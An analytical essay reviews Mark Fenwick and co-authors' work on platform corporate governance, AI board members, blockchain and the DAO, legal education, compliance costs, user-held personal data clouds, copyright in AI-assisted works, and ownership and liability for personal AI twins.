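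Fenwick and Vermeulen also concede that platforms "inevitably" come to rely on hierarchy as they grow, and they cite the troubles of Facebook, Amazon, Google, Uber and WeWork as signs of the danger. The concession is a large one, because if growth makes hierarchy inevitable, the biggest platforms need the rules that lawmakers wrote for hierarchies.

WeWork, which rented out shared offices, fits their explanation badly, because its trouble was not too much corporate bureaucracy. When it tried to list its shares in 2019, its prospectus showed that its founder, Adam Neumann, had leased the company buildings he partly owned and held shares with many votes each. Investors balked, Neumann stepped down as chief executive, and WeWork went bankrupt in 2023. Earlier disclosure and a board able to stand up to the founder might have helped.

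### Direct communication and directors from Silicon Valley

In *The "Unmediated" and "Tech-Driven" Corporate Governance of Today's Winning Companies* (2019), Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen want executives to communicate directly with investors, employees and customers. They warn that involving lawyers makes company statements less authentic and less effective. Their best argument for candour is the case of Nokia, where middle managers learned not to report faults in its smartphone software, and the company lost the market to rivals.

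Elon Musk's use of Twitter at Tesla is one of their models. In August 2018 Musk tweeted that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued, and Musk and Tesla paid $20 million each to settle. Tesla also agreed to supervise his posts and to appoint two more independent directors. A jury later rejected investors' claims for damages, but few companies would want to go through the same dispute. An executive can write in a natural voice and still have a lawyer check a statement that will move the share price.

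The three authors also want more directors who act as "feedback providers", bringing knowledge of technology and markets to the board. Disney, for example, had appointed Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook and Jack Dorsey of Twitter. Both had already left Disney's board in 2018, because their companies' businesses increasingly overlapped with Disney's, making conflicts of interest hard to avoid. The authors also cite Disney's chief executive, Robert Iger, as a technical visionary on Apple's board. He left that board in September 2019, as both companies prepared to launch streaming services. Outsiders who know the most about a market a company plans to enter often work for a future competitor, which is one reason for independence rules.

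The authors draw their statistical support from thirteen fast-growing companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They classify 45% of these companies' directors as feedback providers, but give no figure for slower-growing companies, so a reader can't tell whether 45% is unusual. They also report that ten of the thirteen had never paid a dividend or bought back shares, and conclude that such payments make it very hard to invest in innovation. They count Alphabet, Google's parent, among the ten, although it had announced a buyback of about $5.1 billion in 2015.

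Even with accurate figures, the causation could run the other way, because a company with many promising projects has less cash to return to shareholders. Later events suggest this. Meta, Alphabet, Salesforce and Booking (formerly Priceline), all among the ten, started paying dividends in 2024, when they were already mature and very profitable. Microsoft, the authors' main example of a company that recovered its relevance, had paid dividends throughout its recovery.

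Under Armour, another of the ten, shows why investors want supervision. In 2021 it paid $9 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about its sales growth, which averaged 30% a year from 2012 to 2016. The SEC found that from late 2015 the company had met its targets by bringing forward $408 million of orders from future quarters. This looks like the short-term thinking that Fenwick and his co-authors deplore, but the remedy was accurate disclosure to shareholders, a central aim of the system they want to replace.

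### AI directors and companies made of code

As part of this vision, Fenwick and Vermeulen expect AI to help investors judge companies, for instance by analysing web traffic or the mood of managers on earnings calls. They expect blockchain, a digital record of transactions that many participants keep jointly, to make raising money cheaper. They also expect smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed terms automatically, to handle compliance.

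Fenwick and colleagues add that a platform could raise money without issuing shares by selling its own digital tokens, which would work like loyalty points that users can sell. In July 2017, the SEC had already concluded that tokens sold by an organisation called The DAO were securities. A buyer who hopes to profit from other people's work needs much the same protection whether the company sells a token or a share.

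Fenwick's article with Kaal describes an imaginary games company whose eight human directors are evenly split on a decision that could ruin it, and who agree to let AIMEE, an AI system with a seat on the board, cast the deciding vote. The article presents something like this as a real prospect, and cites a venture capital firm that named an algorithm to its board in 2014. AIMEE might well choose better than the humans, but shareholders can remove or sue a careless director, and neither remedy means much against software. The human directors would have to remain answerable for the decision, so they would need to understand the reasons for AIMEE's vote before accepting it.

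The DAO went further, with no directors, managers or employees. In May 2016 it raised more than $168 million from about 10,000 people, who would vote through smart contracts on how to use the money. An attacker then exploited a flaw in the code to move a third of the funds into another account. The authors treat this as an early setback and compare it with the first attempts at flight. The episode was also a governance failure, because no one in the organisation had the authority to stop the attack quickly. The money came back only after developers and users of Ethereum, the blockchain on which The DAO ran, agreed to change the record. Kaal himself later told the University of St. Thomas that blockchain's promise was substantial but that he had seen no "substantive implementation" of it.

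Cai and Hou (2022), in *Hello Platform Governance; But Never Ending Corporate Governance*, reply that platforms make corporate governance more important. They would use it to represent the interests of users and others through independent directors, stakeholder committees and non-voting board representatives who supply information. Giving these representatives votes would be awkward because, for example, Airbnb's hosts want higher prices and its guests want lower ones. They also argue that even the traditional, shareholder-centred system supports entrepreneurship and innovation. Their view seems the better one, because a platform could get most of the outside knowledge that Fenwick and his co-authors want it to have while its investors kept their protection.

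### Teaching lawyers to read code

Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen (2017) argue in *Legal Education in the Blockchain Revolution* that AI, big data and above all blockchain are changing legal practice, and that law schools need a more creative approach. They later described their "Coding for Lawyers" course in *Legal Education in a Digital Age* (2020). They expect the lawyer of the future to be a "transaction engineer", who helps design systems for doing business and sees that companies use new technology responsibly. Such a lawyer would need to know basic programming concepts and what code can do.

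Suppose a landlord wants a smart contract that returns a tenant's deposit automatically unless there is damage. A lawyer who understands code will see that the program can't distinguish a stain from ordinary wear, so a person must decide. In the DAO, code did the job of a company's constitution, so a lawyer who couldn't read it couldn't really advise an investor. But even experienced programmers missed the fatal flaw in that code, and a single university course would not have prepared a lawyer to find it.

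Denvir (2019), in *Do Lawyers Need to Learn to Code?*, prefers to teach principles of law, design and logic, because particular technologies may soon become outdated. The emphasis on blockchain in 2017 partly supports this concern. AI can now write the code, which also weakens the case for training lawyers as programmers, though they still have to check whether a program does what the client agreed to. Some law schools still favour programming. The National Law Review's *Why Law Students Should Learn to Code in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends Python so that lawyers can look inside the tools they use, and King's College London has scheduled an online coding course for lawyers for January 2027.

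Fenwick's later work on teaching drew on a broader mix of fields. In 2022 he, Corrales Compagnucci, Helena Haapio and Vermeulen published an article on teaching data protection and privacy through law, technology and design together. A running app designed to record its users' routes shows why a course might combine the three. Law students would ask whether users have validly agreed, but they would also need to know whether the routes must leave the phone at all, and whether a tired runner would notice the button for refusing. Fenwick's later proposal for user-held data also depends on combining law, technology and design.

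The books he edited contain material for this kind of teaching. *New Technology, Big Data and the Law* (2017) includes a chapter on purpose limitation, the EU principle that an organisation must collect personal data for stated purposes and not reuse them in incompatible ways. Big data analysis is hard to reconcile with that principle because its value often lies in uses that no one foresaw. In the opening chapter of *Legal Tech, Smart Contracts and Blockchain*, Corrales, Fenwick and Haapio (2019) connect digital technology with legal design, the practice of making legal documents and services easier for people to use.

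### Who bears the cost of compliance

In 2019 Fenwick and Vermeulen complained that corporate governance rules encourage managers to look compliant without changing how they work. By 2024 Fenwick was treating compliance as a central task of business. He, Toshiyuki Kono, McCahery, Vermeulen and Ren Yatsunami wrote about global value chains, the networks of companies in different countries that make and deliver a product. According to the summary in Kyushu University's research record, they argue that traditional legal categories fit these networks poorly. Companies face a mixture of public laws and private standards on human rights and the environment, and often can't tell exactly what they are responsible for.

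The five authors distinguish genuine compliance, simulated compliance and "second-order observed compliance". A chocolate maker, for example, complies genuinely if it looks for child labour on the farms that supply its cocoa and pays enough to end it. It simulates compliance if it collects signed promises from suppliers but never visits them. The third term seems to draw on sociology, where second-order observation means watching how others watch. In that sense, the company would shape its conduct around how auditors, investors and campaigners are likely to judge it. This can do some good if those observers look at conditions on the farms, but if they mostly read company reports, they will reward the company for writing good ones. The distinction is therefore useful to regulators, although companies of all three kinds might file nearly identical paperwork.

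Elizabeth Rockett, Fenwick and Jurcys discuss the cost of such demands in a 2024 paper on the fashion industry. They write that designers face overlapping rules on intellectual property, supply chains and AI, and that the burden falls hardest on small firms and new designers. They call this the "tragic character" of compliance. Basic arithmetic supports their claim about small firms. A supply-chain audit that costs €20,000 would take 10% of the revenue of a designer with sales of €200,000, but only 0.002% of the revenue of a brand with sales of €1 billion. Exempting small firms by law helps only partly, because large customers can still pass their own obligations on to them by contract.

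The argument is weaker for AI rules. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems and mostly on the companies that build them, so a designer who uses an image generator to sketch a coat has few duties under it. Rockett, Fenwick and Jurcys also suggest that firms use AI to keep track of their obligations. That could save a small designer a lot of money on routine checks, but someone must still pay for the software and take responsibility for its mistakes. Unlike a large brand, which can employ a lawyer to review the results, a new designer will probably have to trust them.

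## 2022 to 2026: personal data, AI-assisted works and AI twins

Compliance is also expensive for companies that send personal data out of Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits such transfers unless the company meets strict conditions, mostly meant to keep the data as well protected abroad as in the EU. Many American companies relied on agreements between the EU and the US. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner worried about US surveillance, challenged these agreements, and the EU's Court of Justice struck down the first in 2015 and its replacement in July 2020. Companies could still use standard contracts, but they had to check the other country's law case by case and add safeguards where that law protected the data too weakly. The court did not specify which safeguards would be enough.

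*The Future of International Data Transfers* (Jurcys, Corrales Compagnucci and Fenwick, 2024; first published in 2022) proposes avoiding most such transfers. Under its user-held data model, people store their own personal data and set the terms on which applications can use it. A patient could then decide whether to trade privacy for the diagnostic benefits mentioned in the 2017 article.

### How a personal data cloud works

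Each person has a "personal data cloud", a private online store that only its owner can open. The owner connects devices and accounts to it, such as a smartwatch or a Netflix account, and software copies in the data and converts it to a common format. The owner then downloads applications that run inside the cloud, so their developers don't receive the data. When sharing data, the owner can limit the permission to one recipient, purpose or period.

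The authors give the example of Tom, whose ring records his sleep and whose watch records his exercise. An app called BetterSleep compares the two inside his cloud and suggests better habits. Its publisher might be in California, but nothing leaves Tom's cloud, so no one exports data or needs to assess American law.

This works for the app, but Tom's cloud gets its data through the device makers' own systems, so those companies may well keep copies, perhaps on American servers. Tom can also choose Amazon or Google to host his cloud at a location in Europe. US authorities can order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad, and Schrems objected to American surveillance, so a European company would be a safer host.

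In the second example, Tom is a nurse, and his hospital must check whether its staff are fit to work. An app in his cloud sends managers a green, yellow or red signal and keeps the underlying readings private. That is much better than handing over his heart rate, but a red signal is still information about Tom's health if managers can link it to him, and on a small night shift they probably could. Tom may also find it hard to refuse his employer's request, however many permission settings he has. The authors suggest better versions, in which only Tom sees the result or the hospital learns only that one of its employees had an unusual reading.

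Fenwick and Jurcys (2023), in *Building a 'Green Data' Future*, extend the model to environmental data. Farm machinery, for example, collects data that its makers keep in closed databases, and farmers have little power to change the contracts. If farmers held the data, other companies could build tools to help them farm with lower emissions. The EU's Data Act, still a proposal at the time, now gives users of connected devices a right to the data they generate. But personal storage works poorly for some environmental problems. A city that wants to redesign its bus routes needs data on nearly everyone's journeys, and the residents who volunteer theirs may travel differently from the rest.

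Jurcys has a commercial interest in the subject, as both papers identify him as a co-founder of Prifina, a San Francisco company that develops personal data technology. The environmental paper names Prifina as an example of a company building such a system, and the transfer paper cites several posts from its blog. The disclosures don't give the size of any shareholding and list no role at Prifina for Fenwick. The transfer paper also acknowledges a research grant from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Jurcys's interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but Tom is imaginary, and the paper reports no trial with real users.

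### David Guetta's imitation of Eminem

In February 2023 the French DJ David Guetta posted a concert clip in which Eminem seemed to be rapping over his music. Guetta had used one AI tool to write a verse in Eminem's style about "future rave", a type of dance music, and another to recreate Eminem's voice. He said he would not release the track, out of respect for Eminem and because the law was unclear.

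Fenwick and Jurcys (2023), in *Originality and the Future of Copyright in an Age of Generative AI*, use the case to argue that US copyright law can cope with AI-assisted work. They divide Guetta's process into five stages:

- **Conception:** he had the idea of an Eminem-style rap over his own kind of music.
- **Prompting:** he typed his requests into the AI tools.
- **Generation:** the tools produced the words and the voice.
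- **Refining:** he combined the results with music, and could have edited them or tried new prompts.
- **Deployment:** he played the finished piece to an audience.

Like Guetta, a painter begins with an idea, makes something and decides whether to show it. Guetta's process is new because he prompts software, reworks what it returns, and leaves almost all of the generation to it. Fenwick and Jurcys dislike the term "AI-generated work" because a person is still involved before and after the software runs.

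They then apply the US test of originality, which requires independent creation and a modest degree of creativity. The second requirement is easy to meet. In *Feist*, a 1991 case about telephone directories, the Supreme Court refused protection to an alphabetical list of names and numbers, but almost anything more inventive would pass. Fenwick and Jurcys argue that Guetta meets both requirements, since he thought of the prompts himself and the result is plainly more creative than a phone book. They say the result can be original even though he couldn't predict what the software would produce, just as a botched Easter Bunny cake can be original even though the baker presumably meant it to look quite different.

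The cake is a poor comparison because the baker shaped it by hand, even if clumsily, whereas software chose the words of Guetta's rap. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, and "a verse in the style of Eminem about the Future Rave" is much closer to an idea. Guetta has a good claim to the mix as a whole but a weak one to the lyrics.

The US Copyright Office made a similar distinction in its January 2025 report on copyrightability. It concluded that prompts alone don't give users of current tools enough control over the output to be its authors, and it compared repeated prompting to rolling the dice again. People can still claim copyright in their own material where it remains perceptible in the output, and in their creative changes and arrangements. Under this approach, Guetta could protect any music he wrote and perhaps the way he combined it with the rap, but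 copyright wouldn't stop another DJ from using the generated lines.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted. The court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute when using AI as a tool, because Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author of an image.

Fenwick and Jurcys were therefore right that existing law was adequate, and the Copyright Office also saw no need for new legislation. But it is adequate partly because it denies protection that they would have granted. *Feist* itself supports that result, because the Supreme Court held that copyright in a compilation covers only what the compiler added. Fenwick and Jurcys also object to the Office's 2023 policy of making applicants disclose AI-generated material, since artists never had to declare that they used Photoshop. That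 objection is much weaker if the generated parts are unprotected, because the Office then needs to know what it is registering.

European law seems to lead to a similar result. In *The future of the movie industry in the wake of generative AI*, a 2025 study requested by the intellectual property group 4iP Council, Rosati concludes that film-makers can use AI and keep their copyright if human control remains significant throughout. However, originality doesn't settle whether Guetta may imitate Eminem's voice. Fenwick's work on AI twins is largely about who controls that kind of imitation.

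### From voice clones to AI twins

An AI twin is an AI system built from one person's data to reproduce that person's knowledge, style and behaviour. *Who Owns My AI Twin?* (Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026), which Fenwick co-wrote, distinguishes twins from AI assistants and agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a concert ticket and don't represent anyone in particular. One twin, LuFlot, draws on the writings of the philosopher Luciano Floridi so that students can discuss his ideas with it by text.

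Jurčys, Fenwick and Minssen (2026), in *From AI SIM to AI Twinning*, place such systems on a spectrum from imitation to replication. Imitation copies surface features such as a voice, and simulation models how a person would probably reason. Emulation acts on the person's behalf, perhaps by managing tasks or dealing with institutions. Replication, which is still an aspiration, would continue someone's whole identity, possibly after death. A twin can move along the spectrum as it receives more data and more freedom to act, so the rules for it must adapt, much as Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen had argued for technology in general.

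The spectrum is useful, but it combines how closely a system resembles someone with how much it is allowed to do, and the two can vary independently. A crude twin with authority to sign contracts could do far more damage than a detailed one that only discusses philosophy, so a regulator should focus mainly on what a twin is authorized to do.

### The ghost, the shell and the owner

*Who Owns My AI Twin?* takes its main metaphor from the Japanese anime *Ghost in the Shell*. The "ghost" is the personal data that makes a twin resemble one particular person. The "shell" is the infrastructure that stores the data and runs the twin. Jurcys and colleagues complain that the law favours the shell's owner. In online games, for example, the company usually owns a player's avatar and licenses its use to the player. They argue that the ghost matters more because a twin can move to new software and remain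 the same twin. They conclude that whoever owns the data should own the twin.

Most American and European legal scholars who have studied the question reject ownership of data. Jurcys and colleagues reply that those scholars were discussing data in the abstract, while data in a personal data cloud meets three traditional conditions for property. The data has clear boundaries, because it consists of whatever is in the cloud. The owner has exclusive control, because only the owner has the key. The data is also valuable to the owner. Jurcys and colleagues then apply the same conditions to AI twins.

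The boundaries are less clear than this suggests, because a twin usually relies on a large language model trained on many other people's writing. Jurcys and colleagues point out that an empty data store is worthless, but without the model, even a full one can't hold a conversation. The documents in it may also belong partly to others, since academics often write with colleagues and sign their copyright over to publishers.

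Control is the harder condition, as the authors partly recognise. Unlike the maker of a mechanical watch, the maker of a fitness tracker stays involved after the sale through its app, and a twin can't function at all without the company that hosts it. The authors therefore insist that the host must not be able to cut a person off from the twin. But this makes the argument somewhat circular, because a person whose host can switch off the twin doesn't have exclusive control, and so fails the test for ownership when ownership would be most useful.

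They also want twins to be portable, so that people can move them between companies. Portability depends on how the maker built the twin, which the paper treats as irrelevant. Some twins search a person's documents and pass the relevant passages to a general-purpose model, and people can move those documents to any company. Other makers train the model itself on the person's writing, and the result may not work with any other model. A law could require hosts to give notice before closing a twin and to hand over everything needed to rebuild it, whoever owns it. In *Data Portability Revisited*, Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) argue that current law on moving data still favors service providers over users, which is a good reason to start with data portability.

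### Private by default

Jurcys and colleagues want personal data to be private by default, so that no one else can access it unless the person opts in. Fenwick and Jurcys (2025), in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, suggest encrypted storage, processing on the person's own device, and federated learning, in which a model learns from data without moving it from where it is stored. These measures protect stored data, but a twin also reveals information in conversation. This is a small problem for LuFlot if it relies on published work, but a twin with access to private emails could reveal their contents to anyone who asked the right question.

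The essay starts from five ethical conditions proposed by the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm. The person being copied must consent, the twin must have some positive value, users must know what they are talking to, the twin's makers must limit foreseeable harm, and the twin must appear only in suitable settings. Fenwick and Jurcys think these conditions need legal force. They would treat unauthorised copying of a person as a form of identity theft and give people "dominion" over the data behind their twins, including the right to exclude others and to profit from its use.

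The rule against unauthorised copying is the most useful of these proposals, and it doesn't depend on owning data. It would also fill a gap. Rosati notes that English law gives people no general right over their own image and that protection elsewhere in Europe varies widely.

Ownership also creates problems, because people can sell what they own and creditors can seize it. Jurcys and colleagues compare a twin to an arm or a face, which no court would let a creditor take. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) takes the comparison further by treating personal data as part of the person and rejecting its use as a tradable commodity. Fenwick and Jurcys also call data an extension of the self, yet they want people to be able to transfer their twins. A right to license a twin and later withdraw the licence would fit their reasoning better than full ownership.

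### Other people in the data

Tombal (2023) describes EU data protection law as resting on the idea that individuals should control information relating to them. Much of that information also relates to other people. A DNA test reveals something about the customer's relatives, and an email archive contains other people's words and secrets.

The most serious objection to owning a twin is probably that it can contain other people's data. Suppose a woman builds one from ten years of messages, many of them from her former husband. The messages are in her personal data cloud and only she has the key, so by the paper's test she owns them. He has never agreed to let a machine repeat what he told her about his health. If he can demand that she remove his messages, her ownership is much weaker than the paper suggests, and if he can't, she has dominion over his data too. A sensible rule would let her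 keep the archive but require her to filter out other people's confidences before letting strangers question the twin.

Others object to the word "twin" itself. In engineering, a digital twin is a computer model that closely mirrors a physical system. In *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (2026), Annoni and co-authors consider whether an AI system could be someone's twin in its behaviour, in how it represents the person or in having the same inner experience. They conclude that current systems fail on all three and that the label could mislead grieving families and patients.

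Jurcys and colleagues cite an experiment that supports a more modest claim. Joon Sung Park and others built AI versions of 1,000 people from two-hour interviews, and these reproduced the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own. That is impressive and could be very useful for research, but a hospital deciding whether to stop treatment needs to know about the answers the AI versions get wrong. The metaphor also makes the case for ownership look stronger than it is, because a person's claim to a commercial program that imitates them well is less obvious than a claim to a second self would be.

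### Who answers for a twin

Jurcys, Kozuka and Fenwick (2026), in *A Private Law Framework for Personal AI Replicas*, argue that existing law covers twins only in fragments, spread across intellectual property, data protection, personality rights, contract and liability. They want legal rules and technical design to work together. For example, if a tax adviser's twin gives a client bad advice, a record of what the adviser authorised and which version of the software answered would help a court decide whether the adviser or the company that runs the twin is liable. Ownership could be a burden, because a person who claims a twin's earnings will find it harder to deny responsibility for its mistakes.

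Another approach would be to make the AI itself a legal person, able to hold rights and owe duties as a company does. Fenwick and Stefan Wrbka discussed this in a 2022 chapter and again in a 2024 chapter on avatars. *Who Owns My AI Twin?* calls a twin a new "life form" but treats it as property, so a human is responsible for it. That seems preferable while twins have no money to pay damages.

An AI twin's writing raises the copyright question again. Wolters Kluwer's *Who Owns Outputs Generated with AI Twins?* discusses a hypothetical in which someone asks "Paul AI", the twin of a copyright lawyer, for a 1,000-word article. The lawyer might own the article because the twin draws on years of the lawyer's work, or the user might own it because they thought of the request. It is also possible that nobody owns it, which is closest to the Copyright Office's position. In that case, a publisher could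 print the article without paying the lawyer or the user, unless the article repeated passages the lawyer had already written.
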